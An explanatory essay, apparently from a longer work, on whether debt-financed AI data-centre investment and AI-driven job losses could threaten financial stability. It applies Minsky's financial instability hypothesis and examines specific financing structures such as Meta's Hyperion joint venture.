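# Debt-financed AI investment and financial stability during rapid automation

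## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs on large numbers of specialised chips in purpose-built data centres, and since 2025 the companies that build those centres have borrowed to pay for a growing share of them. Over the same period, AI has begun to do work that employers used to pay people to do. Each development creates a risk for lenders. The builders may earn too little from AI to repay what they owe. Or AI may be very profitable because it replaces workers, who may then fall behind on their own debts. Central banks, investors and economists argued for much of 2026 about whether either risk, or both together, could cause a financial crisis.

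Most of the money for the buildout comes from the hyperscalers, the very large cloud companies Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. Until 2024 they covered most of their spending with cash from their businesses. In *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?*, Stefan Hepp of the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business puts their capital spending at about $380 billion in 2025 and roughly double that in 2026. Their bond sales averaged about $28 billion a year from 2020 to 2024, reached about $120 billion in 2025 and passed that figure again in the first half of 2026. They are borrowing more because their spending has outgrown the cash from their operations. Amazon's operations generated $42.4 billion of cash in the quarter that ended in September 2026, and it spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, according to Moltzen (2026), *The $50 Billion Week and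 the Buildout's Debt Challenge*.

Official concern is recent. Ma (2026) reported in *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt* that in February 2026 economists at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, still saw share prices as a larger problem than tech debt. By November the Fed had given data-centre borrowing its own section in its twice-yearly review of financial stability, which none of the five previous editions had done. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*, the Fed found that more than $680 billion of debt had been issued for advanced computing by October, against $130 billion in all of 2023. It also found that seven large technology firms had over $3 trillion more in leases, guarantees and purchase contracts that do not appear as debt on their balance sheets. The Fed surveyed 23 market professionals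 that autumn, and 87% of them listed AI among the main dangers to financial stability, up from 50% in May. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has suggested that AI companies sell fewer long-term bonds, and the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?* starts from his remark.

Others are calmer. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, said in August 2026 that companies with high earnings were managing the extra borrowing, and that the leverage did not worry him as much "right now". The Star's *Furious pace of AI investment on some Fed officials' radar now* (2026), which reported his remarks, also quotes Torsten Slok of the asset manager Apollo, who estimated that the data-centre buildout was less than half the size of the US housing boom. Williams's reasoning is much stronger for the hyperscalers than for the smaller firms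 that build data centres and rent them out, which have no search engine or online shop to fall back on.

### Debt, equity and leverage

A company that builds a data centre makes a capital expenditure, which means it spends cash now on something it will use for years, such as a building, chips or a power connection. Accountants spread the cost over the life of the asset, so the company can report a profit in a year when it spends far more cash than it takes in. It can fill the gap with equity or debt. Equity is money from shareholders, who own the company and have a claim only on whatever profit is left over. Debt is money the company has promised to repay with interest on fixed dates, whether or not the data centre finds customers.

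Suppose a developer builds a data centre for $10 billion, with $2 billion from its shareholders and $8 billion from lenders. Leverage is the ratio of debt to equity or to total assets, and here it is high because debt covers 80% of the cost. If the building and its chips turn out to be worth $9 billion, the shareholders lose half their money and the lenders lose nothing. If they are worth $7 billion, the shareholders lose their whole stake and the lenders lose $1 billion. Had the shareholders paid for everything themselves, the same fall to $7 billion would have cost them 30% of their investment, and no one else would have lost money. Owners like leverage because it also magnifies gains. If the data centre turns out to be worth $12 billion, the shareholders double their money.

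A default is a failure to make a promised payment, or sometimes a breach of another condition in the loan contract, such as a limit on the size of the loan relative to the value of the asset. The lender can then usually seize and sell the collateral, which is whatever the borrower pledged as security.

A borrower can default while it still has income. Our developer probably planned to repay the $8 billion by refinancing, which means taking out a new loan to pay off the old one, rather than by saving up rent. Refinancing depends on what lenders think of the asset when the loan falls due. Faster models displace AI chips every two or three years, Hepp writes, and nobody yet knows what a used chip is worth. A developer that has never missed an interest payment could reach year five and find that no lender will lend it close to what it owes.

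Much of the borrowing by such firms is private credit, meaning loans made by investment funds rather than by banks or through public bond markets. According to *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (an institution that serves central banks), the fund and the borrower usually negotiate the terms directly, and the fund keeps the loan until it matures. Because the loan rarely changes hands, outsiders have no market price that would show when repayment is becoming doubtful.

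The last term, the labour share, comes from national accounting and means the part of a country's income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. Most of the rest goes to the owners of businesses and property. An insurer that replaces half its claims staff with software moves income from workers to owners. Total income may well rise, but less of it goes to the workers who have mortgages to repay.

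### A market crash and a financial crisis

When share prices collapse, shareholders become poorer, but no promise is broken, because nobody guaranteed the price. Investment Executive's *The AI buildout has entered its debt era* notes that venture capital and big technology companies funded the start-ups in the first years of the AI boom, so if one failed, its investors lost their stake but no commercial bank was owed anything. A crash can still slow the economy, because people who feel poorer spend less and companies cut their investment plans. Aldasoro and colleagues find that growth slowed by more than a percentage point on average after earlier investment booms ended, and that the sharpest slowdown among their cases followed the dot-com boom.

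A financial crisis damages lenders. Some fail, others stop lending to protect themselves, and firms and households with no connection to the original losses cannot borrow or renew a loan. Lenders are vulnerable because they also run on borrowed money. A bank with $100 of loans might have $10 of its shareholders' money and owe the other $90 to depositors and bondholders. If it loses $10 on those loans, the shareholders' money is gone and the bank fails. A family that owns $100 of shares outright can lose $40 and still pay its bills. A dollar of loss therefore does more harm to a lender than to someone who owns shares outright, and the danger grows with the lender's own leverage and with how quickly its funders can demand their money back.

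Hepp's stress test tries to measure the gap between the two kinds of loss. In its severe case, AI-linked shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion of value, while lenders to AI infrastructure lose $60 billion to $140 billion, around one dollar for every hundred or more that shareholders lose. The figures rest on illustrative assumptions, and he gives no probability for them. Some inputs are uncertain, including the private-credit total, which is his own estimate, and the guarantees that chip suppliers give on behalf of their customers, which he could not reliably measure. The test also leaves out mortgages, car loans and other debt that people repay out of wages. Still, for the AI debt itself, only a very large error would close a gap of a hundred to one.

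The two kinds of loss are connected, and Hepp lists ways a fall in share prices can affect loans. Someone who has borrowed against shares may have to repay as soon as the shares drop below an agreed value. Lenders may mark down collateral and lend less against it. A data centre's tenant may look like a worse credit risk just when the developer needs to refinance. This is why a central bank that watches for crises looks at more than share prices. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) for May groups the financial system's weak points under asset valuations, borrowing by businesses and households, leverage among financial firms, and funding risk, which is the chance that those firms' funders pull out. High valuations alone are enough to set up a crash, but a crisis also requires trouble under the other headings.

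*美联储重磅报告：AI推高股票估值，数据中心热潮堪比本世纪初互联网* (樊, 2026) reports that, in the Fed's November readings, share valuations were high, the combined debt of businesses and households was moderate, and banks were sound. But the readings put hedge fund leverage at its highest since the data began in 2013.

### The revenue-shortfall case and the wage-loss case

In the revenue-shortfall case, AI sales disappoint and the companies that borrowed to build data centres cannot repay their debts. For example, a small cloud company borrows against its chips and rents them out by the hour. Its customers decide that their AI projects are not worth the expense and cut their budgets. Rental income drops, the company misses a payment, and the lender seizes the ageing chips just as other lenders are trying to sell theirs.

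In the wage-loss case, AI works as its makers hoped and replaces many workers. Loans that depend on wages go bad, as do loans to firms whose products AI makes obsolete. For example, an insurer might hand its claims processing to an AI service that works well. The insurer pays on time and the data centre's lenders are repaid in full, but a former claims processor who finds a new job at half the old salary stops paying the mortgage. There is little sign of this on a large scale so far. The Fed governor Michael Barr said in September 2026 that AI had not yet had a material effect on the labour market, though governments and businesses should prepare for one (Campbell, 2026, *Barr*). Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, doubts both cases. He sees little evidence of financial fragility that would matter to the wider economy, or of job displacement on a scale that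 calls for special policies.

The same news can ease one of the two worries and worsen the other. A new model that does an accountant's job well is good for whoever lent against the data centre and bad for whoever lent to the accountant, so a lender with both loans has a kind of insurance. People often combine the two worries anyway. The market professionals who answered the Fed's spring survey, which the Federal Reserve's *Near-Term Risks to the Financial System* summarises, raised debt-financed capital spending and risks to the labour market together. But anyone who points to weak AI sales as a sign of danger cannot also point to mass replacement of workers without explaining how both could be true at once.

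The explanation depends on who keeps the money an employer saves. Suppose a firm replaces a clerk who costs $80,000 a year with an AI service that costs $8,000. The clerk's household loses $80,000, while the AI company gains only $8,000 to help repay the lenders that financed the data centres. The other $72,000 goes to the firm's owners, or to its customers through lower prices. Across ten million such jobs, wages fall by $800 billion and AI sales rise by $80 billion, which is about a tenth of what the hyperscalers are on course to spend on capital projects in 2026 alone. Workers then lose income faster than AI companies gain it, and the loans to both are in trouble.

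| | Wages hold up | Wages fall sharply |
|---|---|---|
| AI sales cover the debt | Neither group of loans is in trouble | Wage-loss case |
| AI sales fall short | Revenue-shortfall case | Both at once |

The $8,000 figure is invented, and the result depends on it. At $60,000 a job, the same ten million replacements would bring in $600 billion a year, and the data centres' lenders would have less reason to worry. Competition pushes the price down. Hepp mentions that in July 2026 a Chinese laboratory released a free model that came close to the leading American systems. A free model can replace a clerk as well as an expensive one can, but someone still has to rent the chips to run it, so data centre owners would lose less than the companies that sell models.

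### From borrowing to lenders

Borrowing to build data centres could cause lenders to fail through a series of steps, none of which is certain. A company that borrows commits to fixed payments, and the economist Hyman Minsky based his theory of financial crises on how well borrowers' income covers such payments. The company has to make them from AI revenue, some of which comes from new products and some from money that employers used to spend on wages. When wages fall, household spending tends to fall too, by an amount that depends on how much of the saved money is spent by the people who receive it. Lower spending cuts the profits of ordinary businesses, including those that buy AI, and so reduces the revenue available to pay the data-centre debt. Borrowers default when their wages or profits no longer cover their loan payments.

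The losses then reach the lenders, and their effect on financial stability depends heavily on which lenders bear them. Hepp expects AI-infrastructure losses to fall first on private-credit funds and, through them, on pension plans and endowments. Aldasoro and colleagues note that most such funds lock in their investors' money for around four to eight years, so those investors cannot start a run. Bank depositors, by contrast, can ask for their money back the same day. According to Lichtenberg, the Fed puts the exposure of the largest US banking groups to big technology firms, data-center developers, private-credit vehicles, utilities and related borrowers at close to $1 trillion. Exposure is the amount at stake, not a forecast of loss.

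## Minsky's theory of how debt becomes fragile

Hyman Minsky (1919–1996) was an American economist who studied why seemingly healthy economies keep producing financial crises. Under his financial instability hypothesis, good years weaken the system. When most borrowers repay, lenders ask for less protection and borrowers take on more debt for each dollar of income, until a modest disappointment makes many of them default at once. This can happen without a war or policy blunder. Minsky set out the argument at length in his 1986 book, *Stabilizing an Unstable Economy*. According to the Levy Economics Institute's page about the book, he was more concerned with people's behavior during the boom than with the crash. The institute, part of Bard College in New York State, was his last workplace, and economists there now apply his ideas to AI.

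In *The Financial Instability Hypothesis*, Minsky (1992) reduced his argument to two theorems. The first is that an economy can be stable or unstable depending on how its firms, households and governments finance themselves. The second is that a long prosperity moves it from stable to unstable financing.

### Hedge, speculative and Ponzi finance

Minsky distinguished the two kinds of financing by comparing the cash a borrower earns from its operations with the payments its debts require. Let C be the cash flow in a year, I the interest due and P the principal due.

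| Class | Condition | Position of the borrower |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge | C ≥ I + P | Pays everything out of income |
| Speculative | I ≤ C < I + P | Pays the interest but needs new loans to replace old ones |
| Ponzi | C < I | Must borrow more or sell assets just to pay the interest |

Hedge finance has nothing to do with hedge funds. The third class takes its name from Charles Ponzi, who paid early investors with later investors' money, but a Ponzi borrower in Minsky's sense may be perfectly honest. Banks are speculative borrowers, since they could never repay all their depositors out of a year's income. (The 1992 paper lists them as "typically hedge units" just after defining the speculative class, which looks like a slip.)

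Suppose a data centre owes $8 billion at 7%, repayable in ten equal yearly payments. Interest in the first year is $0.56 billion. Each payment is 8 × 0.07 ÷ (1 − 1.07⁻¹⁰), or about $1.14 billion, so the principal due in the first year is about $0.58 billion.

With a cash flow of $1.3 billion a year, the data centre is a hedge borrower: it can pay the interest and principal due with $0.16 billion to spare. At $0.8 billion it is a speculative borrower, able to pay the interest and $0.24 billion of the principal due, but it has to borrow the other $0.34 billion. If lenders go on refinancing it at 7%, it will still owe about $4.7 billion after ten years, when its original chips will be long out of date. At $0.4 billion it is a Ponzi borrower, $0.16 billion short of the interest alone. If the lender adds each year's shortfall to the loan, the debt grows to about $10.2 billion after ten years.

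Now suppose the rate is 9%, because the loan has a floating rate or the owner has to refinance at a bad time. Interest rises to $0.72 billion and the full payment to about $1.25 billion.

| Yearly cash flow | Class at 7% | Class at 9% |
|---|---|---|
| $1.3 billion | Hedge | Hedge |
| $1.2 billion | Hedge | Speculative |
| $0.8 billion | Speculative | Speculative |
| $0.65 billion | Speculative | Ponzi |
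| $0.4 billion | Ponzi | Ponzi |

Higher interest rates can push a data centre that earns $1.2 billion into a riskier class of borrower even if it keeps all its customers. Minsky expected this to happen on a large scale whenever a central bank raised rates to fight inflation in an economy full of speculative borrowers. Many of them would become Ponzi borrowers, and existing Ponzi borrowers would soon have no net worth left.

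### Safety margins and the two prices

Lenders usually want a cushion above the required payment. Suppose a cautious lender insists on an expected cash flow of 1.5 times the payment, or $1.71 billion for the loan at 7%. Cash flow would have to fall by more than a third before the data centre could not cover the payment. After several years in which every such loan has performed, a rival offers the same loan but requires only 1.1 times the payment, or $1.25 billion, so a 10% fall would be enough to leave the data centre short.

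Minsky had reasons for expecting cushions to shrink in this way. Short-term loans usually cost less than long-term ones, so a firm can raise its profits by financing a ten-year asset with one-year loans, as long as it can keep renewing them. Bankers, whom he called "merchants of debt", make their living by lending and inventing new kinds of loan. He pictured business people as enthusiastic about profit forecasts and their bankers as sceptical. But a sceptical banker who turns down loans that other banks make, and that borrowers then repay, loses business and probably some confidence.

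The boom leads to physical investment through two prices. The price of new investment goods, such as chips and buildings, depends on wages, materials and suppliers' margins. The price of existing assets is what buyers will pay today for income they expect later, so it can change overnight. Firms invest when an asset would be worth more than it costs to build. If a data centre costs $10 billion and should earn $1.5 billion a year for ten years and nothing afterwards, that income is worth about $10.5 billion today at an interest rate of 7%, so the data centre is worth building, but at 9% the income is worth only about $9.6 billion, which is less than the building cost.

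Credit Writedowns' *Hyman Minsky and asset price inflation versus consumer price inflation* explains that a firm that needs outside money must add interest, fees and other finance costs to the price of a new asset. Minsky called this addition lender's risk. Borrowing more also increases the firm's danger of insolvency, so it will pay less for the same expected income. Minsky called this reduction borrower's risk. Both grow with the amount borrowed, and investment stops when the asset's price plus finance costs reaches the most the firm will pay.

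Suppose that at 7% lender's risk adds $0.3 billion to the cost of the data centre, and borrower's risk takes $0.4 billion off its value. The cost is then $10.3 billion and the value $10.1 billion, so the developer does not build. If a few calm years halve both allowances for risk, the cost falls to $10.15 billion and the value rises to $10.3 billion, so the developer builds even though the chips, the rent and the interest rate have not changed.

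### Forced sales and debt deflation

Borrowers who cannot meet their payments from income, and cannot borrow more, have to sell what they own. Minsky called this trying "to make position by selling out position", where a position is a holding of assets that has to be financed. One owner can sell a few thousand used chips at close to the going price, but if twenty owners sell in the same month, the price collapses because the firms best able to use the chips are also selling. The collapse lowers the value of the collateral behind other loans. It also pushes the price of existing assets below the cost of new ones, so orders for new data centres stop. Lower investment then reduces profits at other businesses, a link Minsky based on an equation from the Polish economist Michał Kalecki.

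Minsky took the last stage from the American economist Irving Fisher. Fisher's *The Debt-Deflation Theory of Great Depressions* (1933) traced how too much debt leads to falling prices, which increase the real burden of the debt. Frightened debtors and creditors close out loans, and debtors have to sell goods and assets in a hurry. Repaying bank loans shrinks deposits, which are most of the money in circulation, so prices fall across the economy. Since debts stay fixed in dollars, the net worth of businesses falls faster than prices do, and some go bankrupt. Profits drop, and firms cut output and jobs. People grow pessimistic and hoard cash, which slows spending further. Interest rates fall in dollar terms but rise after adjusting for falling prices.

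Fisher wrote that the more debtors pay, "the more they owe". He estimated that between 1929 and March 1933 Americans reduced their debts by about 20%, while each dollar came to buy about 75% more goods. Measured in goods, their debt therefore grew by about 40% (0.80 × 1.75 = 1.40). The same arithmetic can apply within one industry. An AI cloud firm that repays a fifth of its debt while the rent for an hour of chip time falls by 43% owes the equivalent of 40% more hours than when it started. But a fall in chip rents hurts only those who borrowed against chips. Fisher's theory of depression requires a general fall in prices, and he thought heavy debt without one would lead to a much milder downturn. In his view, people most often borrow too much because they see a new chance to make unusually large profits, which new inventions can create.

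### Sorting real firms into the classes

If Minsky was right, the mix of borrowers should become more fragile in good times. *An empirical analysis of Minsky regimes in the US economy* (Davis, de Souza and Hernandez, 2017) looks for this in the accounts of listed nonfinancial US companies from 1970 to 2014. It compares each firm's cash from operations with its interest and the debts falling due that year. It leaves out capital spending, dividends and share buybacks because these are optional.

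Ponzi firms rose from 10.8% of the total in 1970 to 31.6% in 2014, with a peak of 36.1% in 2002. Nearly all of the growth came in the 1980s and 1990s. It occurred across most industries, so the rise of technology companies explains only a small part of it. Most of the growth was among small firms. In the smallest quarter by assets, the Ponzi share rose from 20.7% to 74%. In the largest quarter, the mix barely changed, and almost 70% of firms were speculative. Hedge and speculative firms together held at least 90.6% of all assets in every year.

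These results support Minsky on the trend toward fragility but much less on how firms became fragile. In the early 1970s, about half of the small firms that became Ponzi borrowers had been speculative the year before. By 2010–2014 fewer than a quarter had, and 71% had no classification for the previous year. Some of these had just joined the database, but more were already in it and had never had enough data to be classified. Ponzi was therefore the first class recorded for most of them, so the figures don't show them moving down the scale during a boom. Most small Ponzi firms were classed that way because they lost money on their operations, regardless of how much they owed. Davis (2025), in *The evolution of Minsky regimes in the U.S. nonfinancial corporate sector*, extended the series to 2024 and concluded that stock markets had become willing to fund companies that had never made a profit.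 This weakens the link between Ponzi status and financial crises, because a loss-making start-up with almost no loans counts as Ponzi under this method, and if it fails, its shareholders bear the loss.

Recessions had little effect either. In Davis's summary, a one-standard-deviation fall in economic growth raised a firm's chance of being Ponzi by 0.7 percentage points, against an average chance of 17.5%. Davis and colleagues also found that seven years of strong growth made firms more fragile, as Minsky would have expected, but the effect was only about a tenth of a percentage point in one version of the test that allowed for firm size.

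Studies of other countries have used smaller samples and various measures. *The financial fragility hypothesis and the debt crisis in Italy* (Rozmainsky and Rodionova, 2021) sorted 163 Italian companies by three methods, because economists have not agreed on one. *Empirical determinants of financial fragility. The case of Colombian firms* (2025) links accumulation to later fragility and treats this as confirmation that stability breeds instability. The American study deserves more weight because it covers far more firms and years.

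### Timing, drift and rescue

Minsky's theory does not predict when a crisis will occur. In *Plutonomy—the AI Edition—and the Coming Crisis*, Nersisyan and Wray (2026) are sure that a crisis is coming but concede that nobody can predict its timing with any certainty. They recall that Wynne Godley, a British economist at the Levy Institute, began warning about the American boom in January 1999. Technology shares rose for another fourteen months, and the financial crisis was more than eight years away. Minsky's 1992 paper has no equations that could produce a date, though the Australian economist Steve Keen later wrote some. A forecast without a date is hard to refute, but Minsky's defenders can answer that he also predicted a measurable shift in the mix of borrowers, which Davis and colleagues looked for.

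They did not find firms moving from hedge to speculative to Ponzi finance within each business cycle. They suggest in Minsky's defense that he may have described a much slower process, in which lending rules and habits loosen over decades, but the data cover too short a period to settle this. Their figures also did not deteriorate in 2008, but that crisis started with mortgages and financial firms, which their sample excludes.

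Governments and central banks can also interrupt the process, as the Federal Reserve did in 2008 when it bought companies' short-term debt directly. Minsky's theory allows for this. He thought that large governments had made a collapse of profits like that of 1929–1933 much less likely, but had also increased inflation. A rescue may also lead lenders to expect to be rescued again.

### The theory applied to AI

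In *Minsky's Vision and the Coming AI-Induced Crash*, a talk at the Levy Institute's anniversary conference, L. Randall Wray, a leading advocate of Minsky's ideas at the institute, said that none of the recent crises had really been about financing investment. By that measure, the AI buildout is closer to Minsky's original subject than the mortgage crisis was, since companies are borrowing to buy equipment that has to earn back its cost. Wray pointed to hype, soaring share prices and heavy borrowing outside the banks that profits were unlikely to cover. He also argued that if AI makes goods almost free, prices will fall towards zero and leave no revenue to service debt. This would be Fisher's deflation with a new cause, but it would happen only if total spending fell. If prices halve and people buy twice as much, sellers take in the same number of dollars.

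Nersisyan and Wray put data centres under construction in the Ponzi class, since these bring in no revenue while interest builds up. Some loans have a payment-in-kind clause, which lets the borrower add the interest to the debt instead of paying it. The growing loan in the $0.4 billion example works the same way. AI companies also own shares in one another and owe one another money, so in their view forced sales by one would pull down the rest. They also say that chips may be obsolete before being switched on, "meaning guaranteed default on debts".

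Classing a data centre under construction as a Ponzi borrower is correct but proves little, because every toll road and power station is one until it starts operating. The risk depends on the rent the data centre earns once it opens. Default is not guaranteed, since a tenant with a ten-year fixed-price contract owes the money however old the chips are. Nersisyan and Wray also wrote in July 2026 that many of the biggest technology firms were severely scaling back their plans, but Amazon's $77.3 billion of capital spending in the following quarter is hard to reconcile with that claim.

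Amazon spends far more than its operations bring in, so it would count as a Ponzi borrower if capital spending were treated as a compulsory payment. Under the rule that Davis and colleagues used, it does not, because it could stop building. Interest at 6% on the entire $680 billion of AI-related debt that the Fed counted by October would be about $41 billion a year, which Amazon's operations alone earn in three months. Wray (2026) agrees in *Artificial Intelligence* that the largest firms have clear sources of revenue, and questions only whether the new revenue will cover the cost of the new investment.

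However, Minsky's hedge class requires a borrower to meet all its contractual payments, and a company cannot cancel a lease it has already signed. The Fed counted $3 trillion or more in leases, guarantees and purchase contracts at seven technology firms. Spread evenly across the firms and over ten years, that would come to about $43 billion a year for each, compared with the roughly $170 billion a year that Amazon's operations generate at their recent pace. Actual payments will vary by firm and year, and some of the guarantees may never cost anything. On these rough numbers, Amazon remains a hedge borrower, but with a thinner margin than its interest bill suggests.

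Oracle has weaker credit ratings than Microsoft or Alphabet and less room to take on debt. In November 2025, the yearly cost of insuring $10 million of its debt against default reached about $111,000, three times the level of a few months earlier. At that price, just over 1% a year, investors still expected Oracle to repay, but they worried about it more than about any other hyperscaler. Wray notes that Oracle borrowed another $25 billion the following February.

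The smaller AI cloud firms (neoclouds) fit Minsky's lower classes better. They borrow against their chips, whose resale value is uncertain. Once a site is open and let at a good rent, such a firm may well be a hedge borrower for the length of the contract. If the tenant then leaves and the cash flow of the $8 billion data centre falls by 40%, from $1.3 billion to about $0.8 billion, the firm becomes a speculative borrower and needs new loans just when its collateral has lost value. A fall of 70% makes it a Ponzi borrower. Wray's example of the industry's tangled ownership includes CoreWeave, a neocloud whose biggest customer is Microsoft. A customer of that size would save money by letting its contract lapse, but this could turn its landlord from a hedge borrower into a Ponzi borrower.

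## How the AI buildout is financed

The assets in an AI data centre lose value at very different speeds, which affects who will lend against them. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a Brookings Institution paper, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that a typical 200-megawatt campus for training AI models costs about $8.2 billion: about $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for extra power equipment, and $5.6 billion for chips and other computing equipment. A building with a large power connection can earn rent for decades, and lenders often put up 70% to 80% of its cost, according to the paper's March 2026 draft. Hyperscalers have usually bought the chips with their own money, but outside lenders have begun to finance them too.

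Hepp of Chicago Booth has estimated the size of each kind of debt. The table lists his estimates, who owes each debt, and what a lender could seize.

| Kind of debt | Who borrows | Who lends | What secures it | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscaler bonds | Hyperscalers | Bond funds, insurers, pension funds | No particular asset | $520 billion |
| Project and data-centre loans | Developers and single-project companies | Banks, private-credit funds, insurers | The site and its rent | $250 billion |
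| Private credit | Developers, cloud firms, AI companies | Investment funds | Varies by loan | $200 billion |
| Asset-backed securities | Companies that pool claims on several assets | Insurers, pension funds | The pooled assets and their income | $60 billion |
| Loans against chips | Smaller AI cloud firms | Private-credit funds, banks | Chips and other equipment | $35 billion |

These add up to a little over $1 trillion. Chipmakers' support for their customers comes on top, as do leases that have not started.

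### Company cash and bonds

When a hyperscaler pays for a data centre out of its own cash, no lender is at risk, but that cash has run short. Capital expenditure at the five hyperscalers was about $97 billion in 2020. In the September version of the paper, Van Nieuwerburgh projects more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. They could sell new shares to fill the gap, but Aldasoro and colleagues consider this expensive for long projects, and it would dilute existing shareholders.

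Hyperscalers such as Amazon sell bonds, which are loans divided into pieces that investors can trade. Most of these bonds are unsecured, which means that their holders have a claim on the income of the whole company but cannot seize a particular building. Amazon can therefore pay its bondholders with income from its online shop even if its AI business loses money. Credit rating agencies place the hyperscalers in investment grade, the category for borrowers they think are unlikely to default. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026.

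The Federal Reserve's figures cover a wider group of borrowers. The $680 billion it counted by October appears to be a total for 2026 alone, since the Fed compares it with a full-year figure for 2023. Lichtenberg reports that, by the Fed's count, borrowers still owe over $1.1 trillion on publicly issued debt for advanced computing, and that private credit deals make the full total hard to measure. At 6%, the interest on $1.1 trillion would be about $66 billion a year. Advanced computing's share of the investment-grade bonds issued by nonfinancial companies rose from less than 6% in 2023 to about 31% in 2026. A pension fund that bought a cross-section of those bonds in 2026 therefore put almost a third of that investment into one industry, perhaps without meaning to.

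The European Central Bank (ECB) found that the extra interest investors demand on hyperscaler bonds had begun to rise relative to other corporate bonds (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). Bonds can lose value this way long before the issuer misses a payment. The ECB also worries that some of the borrowing will outlast the equipment it paid for. If a company sells a 20-year bond to buy chips that last five years, it will have to replace the chips three times before it repays the bond.

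### Leases and the rule that keeps them off the books

A hyperscaler can also rent a data center. A developer finds a site with power, signs a long lease with the hyperscaler, and uses the lease to borrow most of the construction cost from banks, bond investors or private-credit funds. The developer pays the interest and principal from the rent. The developer owes the debt, and the site and the lease secure it, but the lenders rely mainly on the hyperscaler's credit rating.

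Such a loan can go wrong before the rent starts, if the grid connection or the chips arrive late. It can also go wrong when the lease ends, for example if the tenant wants higher power densities than the building can handle. Van Nieuwerburgh points out in his March draft that hyperscalers own many data centres themselves, so they could move work from rented buildings into their own if demand fell.

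Under US accounting rules, a tenant does not record a lease as a liability until the asset is ready for use. If a company signs a 15-year lease in 2026, at $1 billion a year, on a data centre that opens in 2028, its balance sheet shows nothing for two years, although it should disclose the $15 billion commitment in a note to its accounts. When the site opens, the company records the present value of the rent, which is the sum that, with interest, would cover all the payments. At 6%, that is about $9.7 billion. The rule makes some sense, because a tenant owes no rent if the landlord never delivers the building. But the developer has already borrowed against the lease, so the debt exists two years before the lease appears on the tenant's balance sheet.

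Meta's commitments under leases that have not yet started have grown quickly. Its *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to its first-quarter accounts, lists $182.88 billion of these leases at the end of March, some of which will run for 30 years. By the end of June the total had risen 53% to $278.99 billion, according to BTW Media, and Meta signed about $68 billion more in July.

### Meta's Hyperion project

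Many of these arrangements use a special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company set up to own one asset and borrow against it. The SPV's lenders have a claim on the asset and its income but normally not on the companies behind the SPV, and those companies' other creditors cannot seize the asset. The best-known AI example is Hyperion, a data center campus that Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana.

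Meta started building a data center alone. In October 2025, it announced that it had moved the land and unfinished buildings into a joint venture with funds run by Blue Owl Capital, an investment firm (Meta, 2025). The funds put in about $7 billion in cash and took an 80% stake. Meta kept 20% and received about $3 billion from the venture. Development will cost about $27 billion, which covers the buildings and the long-lived power, cooling and network equipment, but not the chips.

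Most of the money for Meta's project with Blue Owl came from bonds issued by Beignet, a special-purpose vehicle. S&P rated them A+, one notch below Meta, and they yielded 6.58%. The size of the issue is unclear. Meta gives $27 billion as the development cost and mentions bonds only as part of what Blue Owl would raise. In a March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh gives $27 billion as the size of the bond issue, within a total investment of about $30 billion. That would make the project about 90% debt-financed, whereas Meta's own leverage ratio was 25% at the end of 2025, based on the book value of its equity. Van Nieuwerburgh also writes that Blue Owl paid about $2.5 billion for its stake, against the $7 billion in Meta's announcement. The two figures are consistent if bond proceeds supplied the other $4.5 billion.

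Investors bought 24-year bonds to finance a campus whose only tenant, Meta, can leave after its first four-year lease. That lease should begin in 2029, when the campus opens. Five consecutive four-year leases would run until the bonds mature in 2049, but Meta can give up some or all of the campus at each renewal date. This flexibility is valuable to Meta because a generation of chips lasts roughly four years, but a lease that may end in 2033 would not normally support a bond due in 2049.

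To close that gap, Meta gave a residual value guarantee, which is a promise to make up the difference if an asset is worth less than an agreed amount on a set date. For example, if Meta left in 2033, when the guaranteed value was $25 billion, and the campus sold for $15 billion, Meta would pay the venture the $10 billion difference and the lenders would get their money back. The payment is capped, and the guarantee covers the first 16 years of operation, until about 2045, the last date on which Meta can decide not to renew.

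Meta has recorded neither the later rent nor the guarantee as a liability, because the leases have not started and it considers a payment under the guarantee improbable. Yet at each renewal date it must either commit to more rent or be bound by its guarantee of the campus's value. Van Nieuwerburgh concludes in a March draft that Meta's reported leverage understates its commitments, and that they will appear in its accounts only as it renews the leases or pays under the guarantee.

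The draft estimates that borrowing through the venture costs at least one percentage point more than if Meta had borrowed directly. On $27 billion, the difference is about $270 million in the first year and more than $5 billion over the life of the bonds. The venture passes this cost on to Meta through the rent. In return, Meta protects its credit rating and still looks like a software company, which investors value more highly than a company that owns a lot of heavy equipment. Columbia Business School slides on the deal show that the bonds' price soon rose from 100 to 110, which cut their yield to 5.68%. The bond manager PIMCO, which had bought nearly $18 billion of them, made about $2 billion. Buyers evidently decided that the bonds were safer than their original yield implied.

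Meta bears the construction risk, pays the rent and guarantees the campus's value, so as long as Meta is healthy, the lenders should be repaid whether or not AI pays off. If Meta were in serious trouble, all three protections would weaken at once, and the lenders would have one enormous campus to sell to the handful of companies that could use it. They would also have less information than usual, because the borrower, Beignet, does not have to file annual financial reports with the US securities regulator.

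Meta has since used the same design in El Paso, Texas, with the asset manager BlackRock. Meta again keeps a 20% stake, signs four-year leases with four options to extend, and guarantees the value of the site, this time up to about $13 billion. The project has $12.5 billion of debt.

Developers whose tenants have weaker credit need another company to back the rent. Fluidstack, a young cloud company, is renting five data centres that will house chips for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, counts about $15.2 billion of debt across the five sites. At one of them, Lake Mariner, Anthropic pays Fluidstack, which pays companies set up by the developer TeraWulf, and those companies pay the bondholders. If Fluidstack defaults, Google can either pay the missed rent and take over the lease,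 or make a termination payment that goes towards the debt. In return, Google received rights to buy TeraWulf shares. Even with Google's backing, the $3.2 billion of debt at Lake Mariner carries 7.75% interest, a higher rate than Hyperion's debt, and TeraWulf still has to finish the buildings.

### Private credit

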